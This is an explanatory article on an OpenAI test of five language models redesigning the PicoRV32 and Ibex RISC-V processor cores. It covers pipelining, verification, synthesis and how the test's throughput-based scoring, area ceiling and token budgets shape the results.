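# OpenAI's November 2026 test of its models on two open-source processor cores

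## How a processor core is designed, and which part of the work OpenAI tested

*Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company's language models redesign the circuits inside computer chips. It covers chips that are being sent for manufacture, among them OpenAI's own Jalapeño and products of the chipmaker AMD, as well as a test of five OpenAI models on two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. In one kind of task a model had to make the existing processor faster, and in the other it had to design a processor from written requirements. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest of the five, had the best average score at speeding up both processors, and on PicoRV32 it scored about twice as high as its predecessor GPT-6 Astra, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026). All five models scored higher when they designed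 from written requirements than when they changed an existing design.

What such a score means depends on how engineers design a processor, and on how far along that road the test goes.

### Instructions, registers and the clock

A processor core is the circuit that fetches a program's instructions from memory and executes them. Each instruction specifies a small operation, such as adding two numbers, copying a number from memory, or jumping to another place in the program if a certain number is zero. An instruction set is the full list of these instructions and the bit pattern that encodes each one. It lets programmers and circuit designers work independently, because a program that follows the instruction set runs on any processor that implements it, even if the circuits differ. Anyone may implement the RISC-V instruction set without paying for a licence, which is one reason so many open-source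 cores use it.

In RISC-V, the instruction "add the numbers in registers 1 and 2 and put the sum in register 3" is written as 32 bits: 0000000 00010 00001 000 00011 0110011. A register is a store inside the processor that holds one number. The last seven bits mark an arithmetic operation on registers. The group before them, 00011, is 3 in binary and gives the destination register. The groups 00010 and 00001 give the source registers, 2 and 1, and the two remaining groups, all zeros, select addition. A designer must follow all of this but can choose the circuit that does the adding and when it does it.

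That circuit is made of combinational logic and registers. Combinational logic consists of gates, tiny switches whose output depends only on their present inputs. A signal takes a little time to pass through each gate. Registers hold values. A program can address only 32 of them in standard RISC-V, but a core usually contains many more that programs can't access, which hold intermediate results. The clock, a signal that alternates between low and high at a steady rate, synchronizes the circuit. Each time it rises, every register copies the value at its input and holds it until the next rise. The time between rises is a clock cycle.

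Engineers write such circuits as code, mostly in the languages Verilog and SystemVerilog. Code is at the register-transfer level (RTL) when it specifies what each register stores and what the logic between registers computes in each cycle. The fragment below extends an example from *A primer on digital circuit synthesis*, in the documentation for Yosys, an open-source program that turns Verilog into gates.

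```verilog
wire [31:0] sum;
reg  [31:0] result;

assign sum = a + b;

always @(posedge clk)
    result <= sum;
```

The first line declares a bundle of 32 wires named `sum`. The second declares `result`, a register that can hold 32 bits. The `assign` line connects an adder that takes `a` and `b` from elsewhere in the circuit and sends its output to the wires. The next line, `always @(posedge clk)`, means "at every rising edge of the clock", and the last line stores the value on the wires at that moment in `result`.

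This code looks like software, but each line describes a physical object, and all the objects work at the same time rather than in the order of the lines. The adder adds all the time, whether or not anything uses the sum. The two statements `a <= b; b <= a;` swap the contents of two registers without a temporary copy, because both registers read their inputs at the same clock edge.

### Why speed is a product of two numbers

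The time between two clock edges has to be long enough for the slowest signal to travel from one register through the logic to the next. Engineers call the slowest route the critical path. If it takes 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), the clock can run at no more than 200 million cycles a second, or 200 megahertz (MHz), which is the circuit's maximum frequency.

A core that did everything for an instruction within one cycle would have a very long critical path. Designers therefore often use pipelining, which divides the work into stages, such as fetching the instruction, decoding it, computing the result and storing it, with registers between the stages. While one instruction is in the second stage, the next can be in the first. This lets instructions follow each other more closely, up to one per cycle in a simple pipeline, though no single instruction finishes sooner.

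Real programs rarely reach that limit. When a program jumps, the core has often already started on the instructions that stood after the jump, and that work goes to waste. An instruction may also have to wait for a number that the one ahead of it is still computing. The average number of instructions that a core completes per cycle over a whole program, IPC for short, takes account of all these losses. Speed in the sense that matters to a user, instructions per second, is then

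throughput = IPC × frequency,

because instructions per cycle times cycles per second gives instructions per second.

Raising the clock speed can lower IPC, as an invented core shows. Its critical path takes 5 nanoseconds, so it runs at 200 MHz. One instruction in five is a jump, and each jump wastes one cycle. Five instructions therefore take six cycles, IPC is 5/6 or about 0.83, and the core completes about 167 million instructions per second. Suppose the designer splits the slowest stage into two halves of 2.5 nanoseconds each, and no other stage is slower than that. The clock can double to 400 MHz, but each jump now wastes two cycles because there is one more stage to empty. Five instructions take seven cycles, and IPC drops to 0.71. Throughput rises to 286 million instructions per second, a large gain but well short of double. If the designer had instead split the stage into pieces of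 4.5 and 0.5 nanoseconds, the clock would have risen only to 222 MHz, and IPC would still have dropped to 0.71. Throughput would have been 159 million instructions per second, lower than before the change.

A designer can instead merge two stages, which saves the registers between them and perhaps a wasted cycle. But the longer chain of logic must then finish within one clock cycle, as the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 pointed out in *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, its article on the OpenAI publication. A core's speed depends on both IPC and frequency, so OpenAI's score multiplies the two.

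Chip designers also trade speed, power and area against each other. Power use affects heat and electricity bills or battery life. Area is the amount of silicon the circuit takes up, which determines much of its manufacturing cost. Designers call the three PPA, for power, performance and area.

雷峰网 illustrated the trade-off with a circuit that multiplies sixteen pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds up the products. If the additions form a chain, all fifteen must happen one after another. If they form a tree, eight additions run in parallel, then four, then two, then one. There are still fifteen additions, but the longest path passes through only four of them. The designer must then decide where in the tree to put a row of pipeline registers. After the first layer there are eight 17-bit sums to store, or 136 bits, and after the third layer there are only two 19-bit sums, or 38 bits. The later position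 needs far fewer registers, but it leaves three layers of addition on one side and one on the other, the kind of uneven split that did so badly in the example above. A faster core can also be larger and use more power, so a benchmark that rewards throughput has to limit size if it is to measure good design.

### From specification to silicon

Designing a core begins with a specification, which lists the instructions the core must support, the signals it uses to communicate with memory, extra features such as counters that measure its performance, and targets for speed and size. Engineers can find gaps and contradictions in these requirements by reading the specification closely, but they cannot yet tell whether any circuit will meet the targets.

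For that, engineers need a microarchitecture, the plan of a particular circuit. It specifies the number of pipeline stages, the number of adders and multipliers, and what the core does with half-finished work after a jump. Two cores can implement the same instruction set with completely different microarchitectures. Engineers use a rough model of the plan, often a program in a language such as C++, to estimate how many cycles typical software will take, which gives them a first idea of IPC.

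When engineers write the RTL, they have to settle details the plan left vague. For example, if the plan has the core wait whenever memory is slow, they must decide what every register holds when memory's reply arrives in the same cycle that an earlier instruction turns out to be a jump. Once the code exists, a simulator can run real programs on it cycle by cycle, and the engineers can count the cycles exactly.

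Functional verification checks whether the core does the right thing in all those cycles. This is difficult because a hardware module has to deliver the right value at the right time. 雷峰网 gave the example of a multiplier changed to deliver its result after one cycle instead of two. The arithmetic is still correct, but engineers cannot simply swap in the faster multiplier if the surrounding circuit collects the result after exactly two cycles. Removing a register can cause a subtler fault. The design passes every test as long as data flow without a pause, but when the receiving circuit stalls and new data keep arriving, they overwrite the value that the register would have held.

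Simulation finds such a fault only if someone thinks to test the situation that causes it or random tests happen to produce that situation. Formal methods try to prove that two versions of a circuit behave the same for every permitted sequence of inputs. This is fairly easy when the registers have stayed where they were, because the software can compare the logic between them piece by piece. When a designer has moved registers or changed what they store, the proof must first match the states of the old circuit with those of the new one and then follow both through time. For a large design, the software may never reach an answer, in which case the circuit could still be correct. Verification takes roughly half of project time, according to the *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 participants by the Wilson Research Group and Siemens EDA, the chip-software arm of Siemens.

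None of this gives a reliable figure for how fast the clock can run, because RTL contains operations like "+" rather than gates. A synthesis program such as Yosys replaces each operation with an equivalent network of gates, simplifies the network, and rebuilds it from the cells that a given factory offers, each with a known size and delay. Adding up the sizes gives an estimate of area, and adding up the delays along the slowest route gives an estimate of maximum frequency. At this point a designer may learn that a stage with a high IPC has made the clock much too slow. Synthesis alone can do little about this, because it largely has to keep the registers and arithmetic units specified in the code, so only rewriting the RTL can fix a bad division into stages. A language model that edits RTL directly can change the structure within which the older tools optimise.

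Synthesis works with gates that have no position yet. Place and route positions each gate on the chip and draws the wires between them, and some savings disappear at this step. For example, merging two adders that a core never uses at the same time should save gates. But numbers from two distant corners then have to travel to the shared adder and pass through extra switches that select which of them enter. The longer wires are slower and may need amplifying gates. Engineers can calculate these delays with any confidence only once the wires are in place. They also check that signals reach the registers neither too late nor too early, at different temperatures and voltages and with small manufacturing variations.

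At tape-out, the designers send the finished layout to the factory. Correcting a mistake before then takes working time and computer time, but correcting one afterwards can also require another round of manufacturing.

The first chips back from the factory often have faults, even when the code looked finished. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), Harry Foster, chief scientist for verification, wrote that only 5% of respondents who work on custom chips reported success with their first silicon in 2026, down from 14.4% in 2024. The great majority needed several rounds of manufacturing. Logic errors remained a major cause, but respondents also reported problems with firmware (the low-level software that comes with a chip), power, clocking and timing, many of which RTL simulation could not have shown. The 5% figure should not be applied to cores like PicoRV32 and Ibex,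 because the chips in the survey are increasingly large systems with many processors and much embedded software. Foster also cautioned that the data do not isolate a cause for the decline.

Engineers usually repeat these steps many times. If the timing analysis after synthesis shows that the clock is too slow, they return to the RTL or even to the microarchitecture, and they must simulate and synthesise the design again after every change. *A primer on digital circuit synthesis* describes this repetition as normal in any real project, and recommends scripts that can rerun all the automatic steps with identical settings. The same scripts make it possible to give the engineer's work to a language model and score the designs it produces.

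### Where the test starts and stops

OpenAI's test covers the middle of this sequence. The two kinds of task start at different steps but end at the same one.

| Step | Rewrite task (speed up an existing core) | Specification task (design a core anew) |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Behaviour fixed by the existing core | Supplied as text, with a template for the core's connections |
| Microarchitecture | Model may change it, starting from the existing one | Model chooses it |
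| RTL | Model edits existing code | Model writes the code |
| Functional verification | Automatic checks; a design that fails scores zero | Same |
| Synthesis | Yosys estimates frequency; a size limit applies | Same |
| Place and route | Not included | Not included |
| Tape-out | Not included | Not included |
| Tests of finished silicon | Not included | Not included |

The models started from a specification or existing RTL, and their work ended with simulation and a synthesis estimate. No design in the test went through place and route or was manufactured. The test therefore covered less than "end to end chip design", the ability OpenAI says it measures.

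Others use "end-to-end" to cover more of the design process. The start-up Architect Labs used it in *Introducing Frostbite* (2026), released the same day as OpenAI's publication, for a processor that its AI systems took from a new instruction set to the final layout file. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026), a set of 33 chip-design tasks for AI agents, also goes from specification to physical layout and measures the timing of digital circuits after layout.

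A synthesis estimate takes much less computing than a full layout, which probably made it practical for OpenAI to compare five models over 9,881 scored runs. Stopping at synthesis also keeps the test focused on microarchitecture and RTL, where designers make most of the inventive decisions. The drawback is that the frequency, one of the two factors in every score, is a forecast made before the wires are laid out. 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI lists timing checks after physical synthesis, which takes the positions of the gates into account, among the additions that future versions of the test should make.

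## Choosing the processors, tasks, models and budgets

### Two small cores

Claire Wolf, who also created Yosys, wrote PicoRV32 to take up as little area as possible. Its documentation recommends it as an auxiliary processor inside a larger design. The core moves each instruction through a series of states (fetch, read the registers, compute, store the result) and mostly finishes it before starting the next, so it has no real pipeline. According to the documentation, an addition takes three cycles, a load from memory takes five, and the average instruction takes about four.

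Researchers at ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna developed Ibex under the name Zero-riscy. The non-profit company lowRISC took it over in 2018 and maintains it for use as a small control processor inside other devices, and the security chip project OpenTitan uses it. Ibex has a two-stage pipeline, in which one stage fetches an instruction while the other decodes and executes the previous one. Designers can add a third stage that writes results to the registers. Most arithmetic takes one cycle, but in the two-stage version a load or store takes at least two, and a branch (a conditional jump) takes at least three if the program follows it.

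These cycle counts give a rough IPC for each core on an invented program of 100 instructions, assuming that memory always replies quickly.

| Instructions | PicoRV32, cycles each | Ibex, cycles each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 additions and similar | 3 | 1 |
| 30 loads and stores | 5 | 2 |
| 12 branches taken | 5 | 3 |
| 8 branches not taken | 3 | 1 |
| Total cycles | 384 | 154 |
| IPC | 0.26 | 0.65 |

A simple pipeline that never lost a cycle would reach an IPC of 1. At an unchanged clock speed, that would make PicoRV32 3.8 times as fast, but Ibex only 1.5 times as fast. PicoRV32 does little work in each cycle, which helps its clock run fast, so a redesign might lower the clock speed. Even at half the clock speed, PicoRV32 with a perfect pipeline would be 1.9 times as fast as the original. The test's area ceiling also leaves room for a second set of arithmetic circuits, which would let a core complete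 more than one instruction per cycle.

PicoRV32 therefore leaves much room for improvement in a test that rewards speed, and weak and strong models can score very differently on it. The drawback is that the first large gain comes from a textbook remedy. Wolf deliberately gave up speed for a smaller core, so a model that reverses that choice has not found a mistake. Ibex already has the most obvious improvement, which makes it the harder starting point, though it is still far from a mature commercial design. 雷峰网 reported that even a 1 or 2% improvement in PPA is very expensive on a flagship product that engineers have refined for years.

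The starting configuration matters too, because both cores have many optional features. PicoRV32 can include or omit a multiplier, a divider, interrupts, performance counters and half of its registers. Its standard multiplier takes 40 cycles per multiplication, but the code also contains a faster one that a designer can switch on by changing one parameter. Ibex offers three multipliers of different speeds and an optional instruction cache, a small memory inside the core that holds recently used instructions. If OpenAI started from a slow configuration, a model could have gained speed in the rewrite task just by turning on a feature that engineers had already written. Neither 凤凰网 nor 雷峰网 reported which configurations OpenAI used.

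Neither core has circuits for floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store fractions. This makes the test easier to run but leaves out a difficult part of the work on AI chips. 雷峰网 described floating-point calculations as harder to rearrange. The order in which floating-point numbers are added affects the rounding, whereas integers give the same sum in any order, and the circuit must also handle infinities and invalid results correctly.

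### Changing a core or writing one

In the rewrite task, a model receives RTL and returns a faster version. In the specification task, it fills in an interface template by following the written requirements. The template lists the signals that connect the core to its surroundings but contains no implementation. The simplified example below uses signal names from PicoRV32, though OpenAI's template may look different.

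```verilog
module core (
    input         clk,
    input         resetn,
    output        mem_valid,
    input         mem_ready,
    output [31:0] mem_addr,
    output [31:0] mem_wdata,
    output [ 3:0] mem_wstrb,
    input  [31:0] mem_rdata
);
    // the new design goes here
endmodule
```

To read from memory, the core puts an address on `mem_addr` and raises `mem_valid`. It then waits for the memory to raise `mem_ready`, which means the requested number is on `mem_rdata`. To write, it also puts a number on `mem_wdata` and uses `mem_wstrb` to mark which of the four bytes the memory should change. A fixed template lets the same test programs run on every design, even when their internal circuits differ.

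The template can also limit speed. PicoRV32 uses one memory connection for both instructions and data, whereas Ibex has a separate connection for each. The invented program above needs 100 instruction fetches and 30 loads or stores, a total of 130 transfers. If a single connection carries one transfer per cycle, the program takes at least 130 cycles, and IPC cannot exceed 0.77 however good the pipeline is. A designer can avoid this limit with an instruction cache, which takes up chip area. If OpenAI kept PicoRV32's single connection, a model had to find and relieve the memory bottleneck before a better pipeline could help much.

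The rewrite task is closer to most commercial work, since chip companies rarely start from nothing. It tests whether a model can understand someone else's code and change it without breaking it. PicoRV32, for example, has one set of registers for the current instruction, which is enough while only one is under way. A pipeline has several under way at once and needs a separate copy for each. The model has to find every place where the old code assumes a single instruction, including rare cases such as an interrupt that arrives during a load. 雷峰网 attributed the lower scores for rewriting to constraints of this kind, because the model has to respect how the old design stores its state, executes instructions and controls them.

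A model that starts from a specification can plan the pipeline first and write everything else to fit. This tests more clearly whether it can invent a microarchitecture, but the result depends on how complete the requirements are. A new core may omit features of the original, such as performance counters. The difference between the two tasks' scores shows how much harder it is to change old code only if both tasks require the same functions.

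The two press reports don't specify which tools a model could use during a run, or whether it learned the results of any checks before it submitted its design. These details affect what the test measures. A model with a simulator can find and correct its mistakes, but a model without one has to get thousands of lines right by reasoning alone, and one wrong signal can reduce its score to zero. Synthesis reports would also help, because a model could see which path limits the clock. In the work for AMD, according to 雷峰网, the models used software from Synopsys, a maker of chip-design tools, to check whether each change preserved the circuit's behaviour and how it affected power, performance and area.

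### Five models from two product lines

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. Sol and Astra are separate product lines, so the version numbers don't form a single series in which each model replaces the one before. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for "your hardest projects" and Sol as an efficient model for everyday work.

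The models' prices differ accordingly. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, compared what OpenAI charges developers per million tokens for several of them. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads or writes.

| Model | Line | Release | Input price | Output price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Neither | Before GPT-6 Astra | – | – |
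| GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol | Before GPT-6 Astra | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Astra | 3 September 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Sol | Between September and November 2026 | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Astra | 17 November 2026 | $8 | $40 |

Fried (2026) gives the September date in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, and Rojas (2026) gives the November date in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, places GPT-6.1 Sol between those dates. The newest model in the chip test had therefore been on sale for one day when OpenAI published the results.

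Only two pairs in this list show progress within a line: GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol, and GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. Other comparisons mix the effect of a newer model with the effect of a different line. If GPT-6.1 Sol scores below GPT-6 Astra, for instance, the reason may be that Sol is the cheaper line, not that OpenAI's models got worse at chip design during the autumn. A jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra combines a new generation with a more expensive line. The same problem affects other OpenAI figures. At the September launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 72.6% for the new model on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

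OpenAI could have separated the two causes by adding GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6.2 Sol, since the test already included an Astra model from each of those generations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) summarised OpenAI's own comparisons of the two GPT-6.2 models. On FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, Sol came within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. On another test, LifeVal, GPT-6.2 Sol scored higher than the older GPT-6 Astra. Writing RTL resembles programming in some ways, so a cheap model of the newest generation might have done well.

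### Token budgets and 9,881 runs

A language model usually does better on a hard problem when it can write more before it answers, because it can compare several plans and check its work. If one model is allowed 100,000 tokens and another 500,000, the extra tokens alone may explain a difference in their scores. OpenAI ran the test at several token budgets, and its main comparison uses runs of about 112,000 tokens each. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) called these budgets comparable rather than identical.

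Willison's informal test, which asks new models to draw a pelican on a bicycle, shows why a limit is needed. GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost 11.55 cents at the "high" effort setting and 88.71 cents at "max", which is about 2,900 and 22,000 tokens at the output price, ignoring the short prompt. GPT-6 Astra used about 12,600 tokens at "max". Comparing the two models at their highest settings would therefore have given the newer one far more tokens to work with.

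A budget of 112,000 tokens is enough for serious work on a processor, but it limits trial and error. PicoRV32's main file has about 3,000 lines. At ten tokens a line, reading it once takes about 30,000 tokens, and writing a complete new version takes about as many again. If OpenAI counted both, a model in the rewrite task would have used more than half its budget on these two steps. The specification task has no old file to read, which leaves more of the same budget for design. This could explain part of the gap between the two tasks, and comparing the gap at larger budgets would help show how much.

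OpenAI says that the GPT-6.2 models need fewer output tokens for demanding tasks, so GPT-6.2 Astra may do more useful work within a fixed budget. Keverenge reported that early testers of the GPT-6.2 models complained of unproductive loops, which would waste tokens, and of tasks that ended too soon, which would leave tokens unused. OpenAI believed that some of these testers had missed last-minute improvements.

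The same number of tokens can cost different amounts with different models. If a run consisted entirely of output, 112,000 tokens would cost $4.48 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $1.12 with GPT-6.1 Sol. For the price of that Astra run, a company could run Sol four times, test all four designs and keep the best. Whether that beats one run of Astra depends on how much Sol's designs vary, which can't be determined from an average score.

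Computer time is another possible measure. In IC-Atlas, Wong tracks the best design an agent has reached as its processor work accumulates. An agent scores higher if it improves early, and lower if many of its intermediate designs fail the checks. This measure includes simulation and synthesis, which a token budget largely misses, since a model with tools could write a few words and start an hour of simulation. For comparing language models alone, though, tokens are simpler to count and do not depend on the speed of the computer that runs the tools.

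The 9,881 scored runs cover 20 combinations of five models, two tasks and two cores, an average of about 494 runs per combination. Each combination was tested at several budgets, but the press reports don't include the number of budgets or the number of runs at each. If there were five budgets, for example, each combination would have an average of about 99 runs per budget.

The number of runs determines how far chance can move an average. The standard error is how much an average would typically vary if someone repeated the experiment, and it equals the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of the number of runs. Scores in this test lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation can be at most about 0.5. With 99 runs, the standard error is then no more than 0.05, and a difference of 0.2 between two models would be hard to explain by chance. With ten runs,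 it could be as high as 0.16, and the same difference would be weak evidence that one model is better.

Wong divided the effort very differently. IC-Atlas has 396 runs by six agents on 33 tasks, or two runs per agent and task if they are evenly spread. Two runs give little evidence of how reliably an agent handles one circuit, but 33 tasks give much more evidence of the range of circuits it can handle. OpenAI's thousands of runs can measure performance on PicoRV32 and Ibex quite precisely, but more runs on those two cores would not show whether a model could do as well on a third.

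## Scoring a design: correctness, size and speed

Each scored run ended with one processor design, and the test turned that design into a number between 0 and 1. Simulation comes first, to check that the core works. The design must also stay within the area ceiling, 16 times the area of the original core. The test then takes the average IPC on programs that the model has not seen, multiplies it by the maximum frequency that Yosys estimates, and divides the product by the best throughput observed for that core. A design that fails a check or exceeds the ceiling scores zero, as 雷峰网 reported. In symbols:

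score = 0, if the design fails a check or has more than 16 times the original area

score = (G × f) / T, otherwise

G is the geometric mean of the design's IPC over the hidden workloads, f is its estimated maximum frequency, and T is the best throughput observed for that core.

### Passing the checks

To check a core in simulation, engineers run test programs on it and compare the results with correct ones. The correct results usually come from a simple piece of software that executes the same instructions one after another, without a pipeline or a clock. The comparison has to cover the numbers in the registers and in memory, which a program can observe. A cycle-by-cycle comparison would fail a faster core just for delivering its results earlier than the original.

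Suppose a program adds registers 1 and 2, puts the sum in register 3, and in the next instruction subtracts register 1 from register 3. In a typical pipeline fault, the subtraction reads register 3 before the sum arrives. To prevent this, the designer must either make the subtraction wait or add wires that carry the sum straight from the adder to the next instruction. If a model does neither, the core subtracts from the old value in register 3, and the program ends with a wrong result. PicoRV32 has no real pipeline, so a model that gives it one must also add one of these mechanisms.

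Neither 凤凰网 nor 雷峰网 described the checks in detail, so it is unclear how many test programs a design had to pass. More thorough checks make it less likely that a faulty core gets a score, though simulation can always miss a fault.

Giving zero for any failure is strict but sensible, because a core that occasionally adds wrongly is useless to most buyers, and partial credit would let a model gain speed by leaving out the hardest instructions. Over many runs, a model can still do well with ambitious designs that often fail. Suppose a cautious change to an existing core scores 0.30 when it passes the checks, which it does 95% of the time, for an average of 0.285. A complete redesign that scores 0.70 when it passes has a higher average as long as it passes more than 41% of the time.

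### Sixteen times the original area

The area ceiling stops a model from adding so much memory and so many arithmetic units that the result barely resembles a small core. It still leaves a lot of room for additions, as a hypothetical core of 10,000 gates shows.

| Part | Gates |
|---|---|
| Original core | 10,000 |
| Pipeline registers and control | 10,000 |
| Fast multiplier | 8,000 |
| Branch predictor | 5,000 |
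| Instruction cache of 1 kilobyte | 49,000 |
| Total | 82,000 |
| Ceiling | 160,000 |

The cache is by far the largest item because it stores 8,192 bits, each taking about six gates if synthesis builds them from ordinary registers. Even so, the improved core uses only about half the permitted area, so a model could add a second set of arithmetic units and stay well below the limit.

Below the ceiling, area has no effect on the score. A design with 15 times the original area that completes 300 million instructions a second would score 7% higher than one with 3 times the area that completes 280 million. A chip company would often prefer the smaller design, because five copies would fit in the same space and could together complete 1,400 million instructions a second if the work divides into five independent parts. 雷峰网 called the ceiling fairly loose, and according to 凤凰网, OpenAI wants stricter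 area limits in future versions.

The limit also depends on what the original core contains. If the original already has the 8,000-gate multiplier, the limit rises by 128,000 gates. A bare configuration of the same core leaves much less space for a cache or a second arithmetic unit.

The score does not include power. Suppose a redesign has 15 times the area of the original, runs at the same clock speed and voltage, and runs programs three times as fast. If the same share of its gates switches in each cycle, it uses about 15 times the power and five times the energy per instruction. Its score would triple, even though it would be a poor choice for a controller in a battery-powered device.

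### Instructions per cycle on hidden programs

The workloads are the programs that the test runs to measure a core's IPC. If a model knew them, it could tailor the core to them. For example, if one program spent most of its time in a loop of 40 instructions, a cache for exactly 40 instructions would speed it up greatly. Another program with a loop of 60 instructions might gain almost nothing, because new instructions would keep pushing out old ones before the loop returned to them. Hiding the workloads makes such tailoring risky and favours changes that help most programs.

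A model can still guess what kind of programs OpenAI's hidden workloads are, because engineers often measure small cores with short standard programs such as CoreMark and Dhrystone, which models are likely to know from their training data. The press reports don't give the workloads' names or number. A set of three short programs would reward a narrower range of improvements than a set of thirty.

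IPC is a fair measure only if every design runs the same instructions. A core without a multiplication instruction can still multiply by running a short routine of additions and shifts. Suppose that routine takes 100 instructions and 110 cycles, while a core with a multiplier needs one instruction and four cycles. The first core has an IPC of 0.91 and the second only 0.25, yet the first takes more than 27 times as long. OpenAI's IPC comparison is fair if it compiled each workload once and ran the same machine code on every design for a given core.

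To combine the IPCs, the test uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the n values and takes the nth root:

G = (IPC₁ × IPC₂ × … × IPCₙ)^(1/n).

If a design has IPCs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three invented programs, the geometric mean is the cube root of their product, 0.162, or about 0.55. The arithmetic mean, the sum divided by three, is 0.6.

Doubling the IPC on the fastest program, from 0.9 to 1.8, raises the arithmetic mean by 50%, but doubling it on the slowest, from 0.3 to 0.6, raises the mean by only 17%. Either change raises the geometric mean by 26%, so a model gets no more credit for speeding up a fast program than for speeding up a slow one by the same factor.

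But the geometric mean doesn't measure how long a set of programs takes to run. If each of the three programs has a million instructions, the design above needs 6.11 million cycles to run them all. A design with an IPC of 0.5 on every program needs only 6 million, so it finishes first at the same clock speed. But it scores lower, because its geometric mean is only 0.50. The difference is small here, but it could change which of two closely matched designs ranks higher.

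### Clock speed, throughput and the final score

All workloads run on the same circuit, so its critical path sets one maximum frequency for all of them, even programs that rarely use that path. Suppose a division circuit takes 10 nanoseconds and every other path takes at most 2.5. If the core must divide within one cycle, the clock can't exceed 100 MHz. Spreading each division over 32 cycles lets the clock run at 400 MHz. If one instruction in a thousand is a division and all others take one cycle, the program needs about 3% more cycles but runs almost four times as fast.

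雷峰网 reported that the frequency estimates come from Yosys, so they depend on which factory's cell library OpenAI chose. Faster cells would raise the estimates for all designs, but the score is one design's throughput divided by another's, so much of that change cancels out if OpenAI used the same library throughout.

The following invented example puts the steps together. All four designs stay below the area ceiling.

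| Design | IPC (geometric mean) | Maximum frequency | Throughput, instructions per second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original core | 0.25 | 400 MHz | 100 million | 0.22 |
| Pipelined redesign | 0.80 | 350 MHz | 280 million | 0.62 |
| Best working design | 0.90 | 500 MHz | 450 million | 1.00 |
| Faulty design | 0.95 | 480 MHz | 456 million | 0 |

The redesign has a slower clock than the original, but it completes more than three times as many instructions per cycle, so its throughput is 2.8 times as high. The faulty design would have been the fastest, but it fails a check.

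The original core scores 0.22. In the rewrite task, a model that returned the code unchanged would get this score, assuming that the test accepts an unchanged core. A model that averages less than 0.22 in this example would therefore have scored higher, on average, by returning the code unchanged. The original's score is also needed to convert a model's score into a speed-up. Dividing 0.62 by 0.22 gives the factor of 2.8. Neither 凤凰网 nor 雷峰网 gave the scores of the original PicoRV32 and Ibex.

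### Changes that raise the score

A deeper pipeline, a branch predictor and a faster multiplier can all improve a design's score under these rules. How much each one helps depends on the rest of the core.

A branch predictor guesses whether a program will jump, so that the core can fetch the right instruction without waiting. The invented 100-instruction program from the comparison of the two cores takes 154 cycles on Ibex, 24 of them wasted after its 12 taken branches. If a predictor guessed 18 of the program's 20 branches correctly and each wrong guess wasted two cycles, the waste would fall to four cycles and the total to 134, raising throughput by 15% at the same clock speed. The predictor needs memory for the outcomes of earlier branches, as well as circuits to look them up and to discard work after a wrong guess. If the lookup takes too long, it can also slow the clock.

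Prediction also makes a deeper pipeline more attractive. Suppose a deeper version of this core loses four cycles after each wrong guess instead of two.

| | Two cycles lost | Four cycles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Without prediction | 154 cycles | 178 cycles |
| With prediction | 134 cycles | 138 cycles |

The deeper pipeline needs a clock more than 16% faster to produce a net gain without prediction, but only about 3% faster with it. A model that tries the deeper pipeline alone might measure a loss and discard it, although the two changes together would have been a clear gain. The extra pipeline registers take up area and use power in every cycle, but neither effect lowers the score.

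A faster multiplier speeds up only programs that multiply. For example, a program on a pipelined core might run 97 instructions that take an average of 1.3 cycles and three multiplications that take 40 cycles each, as with PicoRV32's standard multiplier. It would take about 246 cycles. A one-cycle multiplier would cut this to 129 cycles, making the program 1.9 times as fast. But that multiplier has to add up 32 rows of bits within one cycle, which can create a new critical path. If that slows the clock by 10%, the program is only 1.7 times as fast. A multiplier that spreads the work over three cycles without slowing the clock makes the program 1.8 times as fast, so it is the better choice here.

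Deeper pipelines and better branch predictors are also among the improvements named by *HWE Bench*, another benchmark that multiplies frequency by IPC.

The specification task lets the models omit some features, which can also raise the score. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI gave performance counters and some additional instructions as examples. A 64-bit counter may have to pass a carry from its lowest bit to its highest within one cycle. If that is the slowest path in the core, removing the counter raises the maximum frequency and therefore the score, but leaves the buyer with fewer functions.

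### A reference that can move

A score of 1 belongs to the fastest working design observed so far for that core, which is not necessarily the fastest physically possible. If someone finds a design that completes 600 million instructions a second in the example above, the other designs' scores fall even though their speeds haven't changed. The original core's score drops from 0.22 to 0.17, the redesign's from 0.62 to 0.47, and the former best design's from 1 to 0.75.

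A new reference multiplies all scores for a core, including averages, by the same factor. Rankings and ratios between models stay the same, but the gaps between their scores change. With a factor of 0.75, for example, a gap of 0.40 shrinks to 0.30. Results from different editions of the test are comparable only if OpenAI keeps the old reference or recalculates the old scores.

The meaning of a score also depends on who produced the best design, which serves as the reference. If that design came from one of GPT-6.2 Astra's own runs, an average of 0.7 means that the model's runs, with failures counted as zero, averaged 70% of the throughput of its best run. The score then depends partly on the model's consistency, and an expert engineer might have designed a much faster core. If an expert produced the reference design, the same 0.7 would be far more impressive. The press reports on the test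 don't identify the reference design.

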